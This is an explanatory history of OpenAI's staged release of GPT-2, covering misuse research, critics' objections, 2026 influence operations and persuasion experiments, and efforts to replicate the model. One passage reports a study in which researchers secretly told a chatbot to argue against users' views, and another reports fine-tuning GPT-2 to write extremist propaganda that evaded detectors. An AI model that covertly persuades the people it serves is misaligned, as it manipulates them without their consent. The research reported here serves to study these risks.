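|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large samples of text from all four models; part of the training text; a first study of how to detect the output |
| 20 August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models; a report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output; an updated report |

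For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different kinds of users could generate coherent text with each size of model, how much work a human still had to do, how strong the demand was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It thought the 355-million-parameter model carried substantially less risk than the full one, and that many groups could already train an equivalent. It said it was still uncertain about some of these points.

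People soon built things on the released models. In May an engineer named Adam King opened TalkToTransformer.com, where anyone could type a sentence and watch GPT-2 continue it. In July the makers of TabNine, a tool for programmers, released a version based on GPT-2 that suggested how to complete a line of code. By August OpenAI had also seen people use the models to help with grammar and to develop question-answering systems for medicine, and it had seen no sign of malicious use. It released the 774-million-parameter model and said that it planned to release the full-size model in a few months unless a partner's findings or some misuse changed its mind. Two days later the two Brown University students became the first to publicly release a model of that size.

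Staged release depends on an assumption that OpenAI never tested directly: that problems with a small model will appear early enough to warn people about a larger one. This is plausible for spam, which takes little effort to try and is easy to spot in bulk, but less so if misuse only becomes worthwhile once the text is good enough to send out unread. A swindler or propagandist who has to throw away half of what the program writes may well keep writing by hand. Seeing little misuse of the medium model over the summer would then reveal little about the full one. OpenAI held a similar view, writing in November that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent.

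### Sharing the full model with partners

While it waited to see whether misuse appeared, OpenAI also began in May to offer the larger models privately to researchers who would study their dangers. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe disinformation that the model writes, and the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after fine-tuning.

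Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement, generated text through a secure connection to OpenAI's copy of the model, or did both. Under the agreement, a partner could use the model only for the research project OpenAI had approved and could not pass it on. OpenAI published a template in August so that other organisations could copy the arrangement.

OpenAI had only four partners for a model that thousands of researchers wanted to examine, and not everyone who applied got useful access. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the fake-news generator Grover, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a smaller model than the full one, without the weights or control over word selection. His group built its own model instead. OpenAI's policy staff had more to research than they could handle alone. Cameron said that in April a colleague had "successfully freaked me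 out" by pointing out how little research they had to guide the coming decisions.

### The Cornell surveys

In the best-known result from this research, 72% of readers in one group found a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a genuine *New York Times* article. OpenAI cited the 72% figure in August as a reason for caution. The result came from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell, who described it in *Not Your Father's Bots*, a *Foreign Affairs* article that Majalla reprinted.

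Kreps and McCain imagined a propaganda campaign in which a person writes the opening of a false story, including the lie, and GPT-2 writes the rest. To imitate this, they gave the publicly available model the first two paragraphs of a *Times* report about North Korea's protest over an American seizure of one of its cargo ships. They had the model continue the report 20 times and chose the three most convincing results. About 500 people online then read the genuine opening, followed by either the rest of the *Times* article or one of the three continuations, and rated the story's credibility. The continuations scored between 58% and 72%. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the proportion was similar in the other groups.

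These results reflect human selection as well as GPT-2's writing, since people had discarded 17 of the 20 texts. They also depend on the readers, whom Kreps and McCain recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the academic study that followed, reprints the three texts they read. In one, an ambassador refers to North Korea's "legitimate game-show celebrations". Another describes DPRK, the abbreviation of the country's official name, as "the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father". The researchers meant to weed out such errors, but each of the three texts has some. If most readers accepted even the weakest text, many must have been skimming or trusting the two real paragraphs at the top.

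That is little reassurance, since people skim real news too. Kreps and McCain later wrote for Brookings, in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that readers could point to dubious passages in such stories and still conclude that the stories were authentic.

For OpenAI, it was more useful to know how much more dangerous the full model would be than the ones already public. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2022) compared the three larger sizes, again using the ship story, with about 500 people for each. Readers found text from the 355-million model much less credible than the *Times* article, but text from the two larger models about as credible, and in one case more so. In November OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model, on a ten-point scale.

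OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because anyone who wanted to deceive readers already had a tool nearly as good. But the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with the model OpenAI had released in August, before it published this comparison. Under staged release, a laboratory that compares each model only with the previous one can release a series of models whose small increases add up to a large one.

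Kreps, McCain and Brundage also found that reading the stories did little to change people's views on foreign policy, so the stories could be credible without necessarily being harmful. Brundage worked at OpenAI, so the study was not wholly independent, though its findings gave the company cause for both concern and reassurance.

### Extremist text

Kreps and McCain had noted in *Foreign Affairs* that a user could not easily make GPT-2 argue for a particular point of view, which limited its use for propaganda. The Middlebury researchers got around this limit by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2 on writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models produced new propaganda for each ideology.

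Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so the experiment showed that a small group with some technical skill could do the same once it had the weights. It did not show that extremists were doing so, or that machine-written tracts would win them followers that their own tracts could not. The researchers also found that existing detection software missed many of the texts, although it could still give an expert reason to suspect that a group was using a generator.

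### Watching for misuse

OpenAI's staff looked for people trying to misuse the released models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, sorts possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources.

People in the lowest tier have little of either and act out of ideology or curiosity. They can still cause trouble. In 2016, for example, Twitter users quickly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. The middle tier consists of programmers with moderate skills who can build a product, such as a tool for filling websites with spam. Some people had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, where both hobbyists and organised trolls gather. OpenAI thought it would take time for anyone to turn such connections into a working malicious service, and considered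 the immediate risk minimal. The top tier consists of what security specialists call advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

OpenAI monitored the two lower tiers by watching online forums where people plan harassment and disinformation. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no actual misuse and no sharing of clearly malicious code. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Participants showed little understanding of machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that press coverage of the February announcement had drawn them to the subject. This is the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone warned of that summer, though this evidence suggests it had little effect.

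OpenAI could monitor only some of the ways people used GPT-2. It watched public forums, but people serious about fraud or propaganda have good reason to talk in private. State-backed groups, which had the most money and the clearest motive, were the hardest to observe, and Solaiman and colleagues say that governments and specialist companies are better placed to track them. The researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not know why. Anyone could also run the released weights on a private computer, leaving OpenAI with no record of the output. If someone then posted the text under a false name, OpenAI would have had to recognise it by reading it, which its own research showed to be unreliable.

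The monitoring supports only the claim that amateurs did not abuse the smaller models in any publicly visible way between February and November 2019. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but could not be aware of every threat.

### The last release and OpenAI's advice

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It cited the small gain in credibility, the lack of visible misuse, and the fact that researchers could use the weights to study detection. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without human judgement and other evidence. It released the detector too, knowing that this would also help people trying to evade it.

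Other groups had released larger language models since August, and Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision. In public, however, OpenAI said it had kept to its timetable after they appeared to give the field a complete example of a staged release. By the autumn, then, the wish to set a precedent was much of its reason for waiting, since the last months of delay kept little from anyone willing to use another group's model.

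People outside the company disagreed about whether the staged release had been worthwhile. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, called it "a useful experiment" that had got researchers to debate the details of publishing risky work. Critics objected that others could copy the model too easily for a delay to matter, or that the delay slowed research into defences.

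Solaiman and colleagues ended their report with three recommendations, mostly about what OpenAI had lacked. OpenAI had found it very hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, so it asked for agreed frameworks for doing this, with help from people outside AI. At a dinner that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held in March, researchers and managers had been unable to agree on whether companies should check for malicious uses when they review papers before publication. The two organisations began a longer project on publication norms in June.

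The second recommendation was to build better ways for outsiders to study a model's risks before its release. OpenAI had negotiated each of its sharing agreements separately, which was too slow for working with many partners. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and giving them access to several models on the same terms, an approach used by holders of genetic data. They warned that every added partner makes a leak more likely, and that researchers who have little money or computing power could fall further behind when models are shared privately.

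Finally, they wanted AI laboratories to discuss unpublished work with one another. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but found the conversations awkward because they touched on company secrets and it was often unclear whom to call. Before February, it had not known whether another laboratory was about to publish a similar model, and for most of the next nine months it could not find out how far others had got in replicating GPT-2.

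## Objections to withholding GPT-2 and how they have fared

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 annoyed many machine-learning researchers and pleased most people who worked on AI policy. CSET recalls that the policy researchers were glad somebody had begun to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Critics claimed that others would soon copy the model and that defenders needed it to build detectors, and people tested both of these practical claims within months. The other objections concerned OpenAI's motives, the size of its advance, and what secrecy would do to science and public trust.

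### The charge of publicity

Before the announcement, OpenAI emailed selected journalists about GPT-2 on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time, and it let some of them use the full model. The stories appeared together on 14 February, and the *Guardian* told readers in its headline to brace for the robot apocalypse. The researcher Matt Gardner wrote, "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," in a tweet reprinted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. He knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, those who called the release a publicity stunt included François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras.

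Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote on his blog that OpenAI repeatedly used its own blog to promote immature work, often by playing up safety. It had once got into the *New York Times*, for example, with the unsurprising finding that a program given the wrong goal learns the wrong behaviour. Lipton conceded that the fake articles might genuinely have worried OpenAI's staff.

Shevlane explains why the warning was likely to sound like a boast. A model adds danger only if it can do something existing models cannot, and doing something new also earns a scientist credit. A laboratory can therefore hardly warn about its own work without implying that the work is a breakthrough. University researchers already resented how well company laboratories advertised their papers and how many citations this earned them.

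People would have been just as suspicious of an entirely honest warning, so their suspicion is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. Its staff had been worrying about the model for months before the announcement, which is better evidence. The complaint about journalists is harder to answer. OpenAI could have shown the full model to outside researchers first, which might have given it some independent support for its warning.

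### A small step forward

Lipton thought GPT-2 was good work but "science-as-usual", the kind of advance that any of dozens of equally strong laboratories might make within a month or two. In 2015 he had himself trained a network to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He agreed that such software posed risks to society, but could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding one example of it. Another researcher, quoted by Shevlane, joked "So it's dangerous now" about GPT-2's small gain on WikiText-103, a test based on Wikipedia articles.

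Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) accepted that the model contained no real leap in method. But Howard thought his colleagues were missing the point, because the hard part in the history of technology has usually been showing that a problem can be solved at all. He had helped develop some of the techniques behind GPT-2 and had been warning about their misuse for some time, but he said people outside the field had ignored his warnings until OpenAI showed them the results.

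Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered the joke about test scores in his Gradient article *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He pointed to GPT-2's far larger gain on LAMBADA, a test that requires following a long passage. Most of that gain came from more data and computing power, and Zelikman saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off. He concluded that people should expect further gains from adding more of both.

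GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT came largely from enlarging GPT-2, with some additional training in following instructions. Lipton was right that GPT-2 was not very different from similar models of the time, but his argument would also justify releasing each of its successors, since none was a complete break from the one before. Shevlane blames the way the field publishes. Researchers build careers on many small papers, so a large change in what machines can do arrives gradually. An employee of the Partnership on AI told him that this made it hard to say which paper to withhold, and had no good answer.

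OpenAI needed to point to something new to justify withholding GPT-2, which also narrowed the risks it discussed. For instance, a government could use a language model to sort through its citizens' messages. But Google's BERT was already public and could do this about as well, so withholding GPT-2 for that reason would have made no clear difference.

### Nobody outside could check

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model, but did not say whether withholding it was right. OpenAI had published a short list of possible misuses without rigorously assessing any of them, and had then withheld the model from independent researchers who could have done so. EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academics the full model, and to consult a wider group of experts before making such a decision again. It doubted that any single organisation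 could judge the effects of its own work objectively.

Several of the researchers Shevlane interviewed agreed. One, whom he calls Bellamy, argued that people learn a model's good and bad uses only when many of them try different things with it. Alexis, a Berkeley student, made the same argument but recognized that if open testing shows that people can misuse a model, "it's too late", because everyone already has it. A member of OpenAI's policy team added that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how somebody might use it to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI needed experts on disinformation.

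These are good arguments against putting the weights on a public website, but not against EFF's proposal to share them with academics. Zelikman, who defended OpenAI, also wanted it to share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract. OpenAI began to do this in May, but had only four partners by August. EFF's criticism of the evidence has fared best of all the objections. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later conceded much of it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to justify including each misuse on its list. For example, it had warned that people would use the model to impersonate others online, but had no experiment to back this up. The exception was the comparison of synthetic and real news articles, which he thought had helped.

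### Power for the laboratories that could pay

Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, said OpenAI's approach hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources. She thought it would do little to stop malicious people from copying the model, because many of the ideas were already public.

Howard estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented processors, or perhaps $100,000 after some trial and error. That would exclude a small organisation but not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election, which he considered the most likely abuser. Zelikman conceded that governments and large corporations could afford to train a copy, and hoped that the delay would give lawmakers time to act. The cost would still deter abusers who are neither rich nor determined,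 such as pranksters.

EFF worried more about the example OpenAI was setting. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and the custom of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. EFF warned that if a respected non-profit laboratory broke with the custom, private laboratories "may start thinking this is an acceptable thing to do".

Some of them soon acted that way. In early 2020, according to Shevlane, Google withheld the weights of a chatbot and Microsoft those of a language model more than ten times the size of GPT-2. In 2023 OpenAI published a 98-page report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its hardware and the computing power used to train it. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* noted. The 2018 report on malicious uses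 of AI, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI, had warned against this mixture of motives.

GPT-2 did not necessarily cause the later secrecy. By 2023 these models were valuable products, and their makers would have had reason enough to guard them. The cost of training any given model falls quickly. Clark estimated in 2024 that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would now cost $250. But the best models kept getting more expensive, so the students Anandkumar was worried about could afford to train only the kind of model that the leading laboratories had built five years earlier.

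### The comparison with Photoshop

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive and deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict the materials and instructions. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people then realised that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren alter photographs, but society came through "relatively unscathed" because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected people to become just as sceptical of machine-written text, and thought they should see it as soon as possible.

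He made one concession, which put him closer to OpenAI than his title suggests. For a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, he would accept a short delay between releasing the paper and the code, so that nobody could exploit it before the public had taken in the news. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to a release date. OpenAI never committed to one, although it released the full model within nine months.

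Zelikman replied that losing trust in words would be worse than losing trust in pictures, because people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words. He was also less worried about individual false stories than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to end net neutrality, somebody submitted large numbers of fake ones in favour, but their near-identical wording exposed them. A text generator could make every comment different. Readers who knew that some comments were fake would then be unable to tell which, and the remedies Zelikman could think of, such as verifying every user's identity or trusting only people one knows, would make the internet much less open.

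Later research gives Zhang's mechanism little support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had thousands of people discuss political questions by text with an AI model or a human. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Familiarity with a technology may still make people warier in general, but it doesn't seem to help them much in judging a particular message.

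### Crying wolf

The remaining objection was that people who hear an alarm about a fairly harmless model may well ignore a later one about a dangerous model. Most people saw only the headlines, and The Next Web argued that these had left the public believing that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. It paraphrased Anandkumar as saying that she was less worried about AI-generated fake news than about fake news about AI. It also compared the headlines with an earlier false story about Facebook shutting down an AI system that had invented its own language, and argued that such stories hurt research and mislead politicians.

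Zelikman defended the announcement as a rehearsal. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example" and thought researchers should work out their expectations on such cases before they met a harder one. Many policy researchers valued the precedent for similar reasons, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. A rehearsal doesn't need worldwide press coverage, but Zelikman seems to have wanted that as well, which is close to what the critics were complaining about. He headed one part of his essay "Legislation Needs Hype" and admitted that refusing to release the model had more emotional force than delaying its release.

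Howard saw a more modest reason for some delay. In computer security, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw before defenders can prepare, and he was not sure he wanted a norm of accepting such surprises in AI. Withholding the model would give people perhaps a couple of months to prepare. But he also believed the only practical defence against machine-written propaganda was for many people to have the same tools. He set out both arguments the day after the announcement and concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

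Nobody has measured how much the episode reduced trust. Many AI researchers remembered it as hype, and Clark wrote that people had seen it as, among other things, "weird marketing for a trinket". But governments kept listening. Within about five years they were holding international summits on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, though by then ChatGPT had given them a much better reason to pay attention than GPT-2 had.

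### What people have done with synthetic text

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2. The documented harm came later, from much stronger models, and most public information about it comes from the companies that run those models.

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also had it edit status reports on a much wider set of covert influence operations. In June OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two further groups of accounts, probably run from China.

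The most successful operation OpenAI has described so far was Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented person who appeared to run a research centre in Latin America. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted in Category 5, on an impact scale that goes up to 6. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

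An Iranian operation described at the same time came closer to what OpenAI had predicted in 2019. Its operators pitched articles to news outlets under the names of invented journalists and placed almost 100 of the articles. The operation combined two items from the original list, misleading news articles and impersonation.

OpenAI has also looked at why some of this material attracts attention and most does not. It concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that the use of AI had probably not been decisive, and that the popularity of the accounts that posted the material mattered more.

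*Fraud and spam.* In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, who had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police demands for payment, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In another case, a dating scam, OpenAI thought the scammers had found their victims in large part through targeted advertisements on social media. These cases show that criminals use language models routinely, but not how much more money they steal as a result. As for spam, Clark thought in 2024 that the most disruptive use of language models was probably mass-producing low-grade web content to make money, which OpenAI had not predicted.

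All of these reports cover only cases that OpenAI chose to publish, and OpenAI can see only what happens on its own servers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that the people it catches may use several models at different stages of their work. The reports are therefore good evidence of how people misuse language models but poor evidence of how often they do so.

### Can machine-written arguments change minds?

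Two groups of researchers outside the AI companies tested persuasion directly in 2026, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared AI models with people who persuade others professionally or in competitions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI models moved it a further 4.6 points, apparently because they wrote more. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived immediately, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against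 it. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Still, the small lasting effect on opinions was more than the human persuaders achieved. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that current models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

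In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the views of people who had not agreed to a political argument. They built a chatbot service, gave 3,160 people a month to get used to it, and then secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, though they did detect a very small effect on a finer scale that combined three questions. In a comparison group, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

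The chatbot failed mostly because it had few opportunities to make its argument. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its targets. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the targets still never encountered the argument. A real company or government would probably have even more difficulty, because the researchers had chosen an issue on which few people hold firm views and had paid participants to chat at least ten times a week.

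The two results are broadly compatible, since current models argue very effectively with someone who will sit and listen, but few people do so outside a paid study. OpenAI's observation about popular accounts is consistent with this. Machines have made propaganda cheap to write, as people feared in 2019, but propagandists still have to get people to read it. Neither experiment directly tests the effect of the flood of fake comments that worried Zelikman, which could mislead people about what others think without arguing with them.

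### Clark's second thoughts

Clark had defended the staged release in public more than almost anyone. He looked back on it in *Import AI 375* in June 2024, by which time he had moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list of misuses had happened, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also found the effects smaller than he had expected, writing that "the internet still has integrity".

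Clark thought he and his colleagues had been wrong to focus on what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, since few organisations had OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse grew only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use, much as deepfakes had spread once somebody built an app for making them. Clark also came to suspect that withholding GPT-2 had encouraged people to build and release rival models just to prove OpenAI wrong. In any case, he argued, nobody can control a technology for long if it becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

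Because forecasters can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when and how severely, Clark had become wary of strong policies based on forecasts, including licences for developing AI. He had a stake in the question, since his employer would have needed such a licence. He also wrote before the operations and experiments of 2026, though these mostly support his view on the misuse of text. He still supported one less famous recommendation in the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

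His essay also helps clarify what withholding GPT-2 could have prevented. GPT-2 did no documented harm on any scale. The scams and influence operations of 2026 relied on later models, which OpenAI and its competitors would have built whether or not the public could download GPT-2.

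## Attempts to replicate GPT-2

Critics told OpenAI in February 2019 that withholding GPT-2 was futile because others would soon rebuild it. An assistant professor at New York University said in the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. It took longer, and the first copy a student announced turned out to be bad. But by late August anyone could download a model nearly as good as the one OpenAI was holding back.

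### What a copy required

OpenAI had withheld the training code, among other things, but this was a small obstacle. It had published the code that defines the network, and Connor Leahy, a student who used it, told Shevlane that this was "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the rest himself, mainly code to load the text and run the training. From late May, programmers could also adapt the published training code of Grover, a similar model.

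Collecting the training data took work but did not require permission, because the web pages that OpenAI had found through Reddit were still online. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the text, so anyone recreating the dataset had to guess the method.

Computing power was the hardest thing to get for a replication. OpenAI had trained the full model for a week on 32 TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. Each TPU rented for $8 an hour at the time, so the training would have cost about $43,000, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Shevlane puts the cost of a copy at $25,000 to $50,000. Most students could not get that much computing power unless somebody gave it to them.

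### Leahy's copy

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. He got his computing power from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends TPUs to researchers and start-ups for free. The first TPUs he received had too little memory for a model of GPT-2's size, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff asked him for feedback on the hardware. He sent detailed comments. When they asked what he was working on, he said he had been trying to build GPT-2 but would need a full "pod", a large group of linked TPUs. They gave him one, and he told Shevlane that he read the email during a lecture and almost fell off his chair.

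The final training took about a week, and Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000. He writes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he himself contributed about 200 hours of work and spent €600 to €800 on preparing the data and testing the code. He had never used TPUs or built a transformer before.

Leahy published this account on 6 June with a long essay in favour of release. He said he would put the model online on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had already released his code and two smaller models, one of which was slightly larger than the biggest model OpenAI had released by then.

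In the essay, Leahy argued that releasing the model might help people learn to deal with misinformation. He did not want to leave the problem to automatic detectors, because people would then have to trust a machine instead of their own judgement. He had other motives too. He told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that its warnings had given GPT-2 a mystique. He thought the mystique put off established researchers but made the project more attractive to him, since he saw himself as a hacker. In Leahy's case, then, Clark was at least partly right that withholding GPT-2 had provoked people into building rivals.

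Leahy emailed OpenAI as he published, and by the next day he was on a video call with Clark and two of the researchers who built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, citing Russia's disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy thought release would be more harmful than he had supposed, but he still planned to go ahead.

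Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris did not think GPT-2 would do much damage, but he worried that the makers of much more powerful systems might rush them out before they were confident that the systems were safe. He saw OpenAI's staged release as an early step towards a custom of taking more time, and thought Leahy was about to undermine it. Leahy agreed at once. He later told Shevlane that the existing custom was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he did not want to become known as the first person to break a better one.

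On 13 June Leahy announced that he would keep the model private. The same day, in *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), he reported that he had established with OpenAI's help that it was far weaker than GPT-2. His copy had a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which GPT-2 had cut the perplexity from 99 to 8.6. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which had been public since February.

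Leahy had assumed that the same amount of hardware and very similar code would give the same result. But he had used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, because the usual one did not fit into the TPUs' memory. He had also cleaned his text differently, and when he tested the model he had let some of the test material mix with the training data. Zellers, of the Grover project, thought Leahy's main problem was too little data, and that he could have produced something much better with another month and more money.

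Zellers had shared Leahy's announcement online as a sign that even an undergraduate could defeat OpenAI's policy. But Leahy's model was of little use to anyone, so copying GPT-2 was harder than the critics had assumed, though not by much. Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. He also thought somebody could use less computing power by starting from his copy, which was one reason he gave for keeping it private.

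His change of heart is weak evidence of whether OpenAI could have persuaded other people. OpenAI's argument about GPT-2 had not convinced him. He accepted an argument about future AI from an institute he already admired, and he thought most people who responded to his essay had wanted him to release the model.

### OpenGPT-2

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published the weights of OpenGPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without public warning. On most tests it did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than OpenAI's 774-million-parameter version.

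Neither student had worked on language models before, according to *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen et al., 2019). They took Grover's code, kept most of its settings, and changed the training task to match GPT-2's. For the data, they gathered links from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, extracted the text from the pages and kept only the English text. They left out Wikipedia because researchers use it to test language models. They also removed near-duplicates and very short documents, which tended to be of poor quality. They released the collection as OpenWebText.

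Their computing also came free from Google, through a contact at Brown who knew the head of the programme. They used about $500,000 worth to train ten versions, of which the first was the best. Their post originally gave the $500,000 figure under the subtitle "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". After a reader asked whether the subtitle meant anyone with a spare half a million dollars, they changed the figure to $50,000, the price of a single training run. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by using slower machines for more than a month.

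The students released the model for two reasons. They argued that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, a great many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected nobody. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, and that defenders therefore needed one.

The first reason, that GPT-2 was easy to copy, is weaker than it looks. The two beginners had a sponsor who let them fail nine times. A spammer without a sponsor would have had to find between $10,000 and $50,000 and do the work, and many would not have bothered. After 22 August the spammer could download the beginners' weights for free. The release probably changed little, because readers found text from OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model almost as convincing, but the similarity between the two models has no bearing on how easy GPT-2 was to copy.

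OpenAI may also have missed a chance to talk to the students. They never contacted the policy team, but they had emailed some of GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions and got no answer. Leahy, who had announced a date and attracted attention, got a call within a day.

OpenWebText outlasted the model. Facebook used it to train RoBERTa, an improved version of Google's BERT. In early 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models popular, it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February. Gokaslan said in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* that it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original. OpenAI also benefited from OpenWebText. The detector it published with the full GPT-2 in November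 2019 was, as it noted at the time, a version of RoBERTa, so the detector had been trained partly on a copy of the dataset OpenAI had withheld.

### Google, Nvidia and Salesforce

Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Programmers have to adapt a large model's code to the chips that run it, and for a while in 2019 a model like GPT-2 was much easier to train on TPUs than on the graphics chips (GPUs) made by Google's competitor Nvidia. A company that wanted to build on the students' work would therefore find it simplest to rent TPUs from Google. Gokaslan called GPT-2 "really good marketing" for TPUs. But he said Google's staff asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, to avoid the kind of attention Leahy had drawn.

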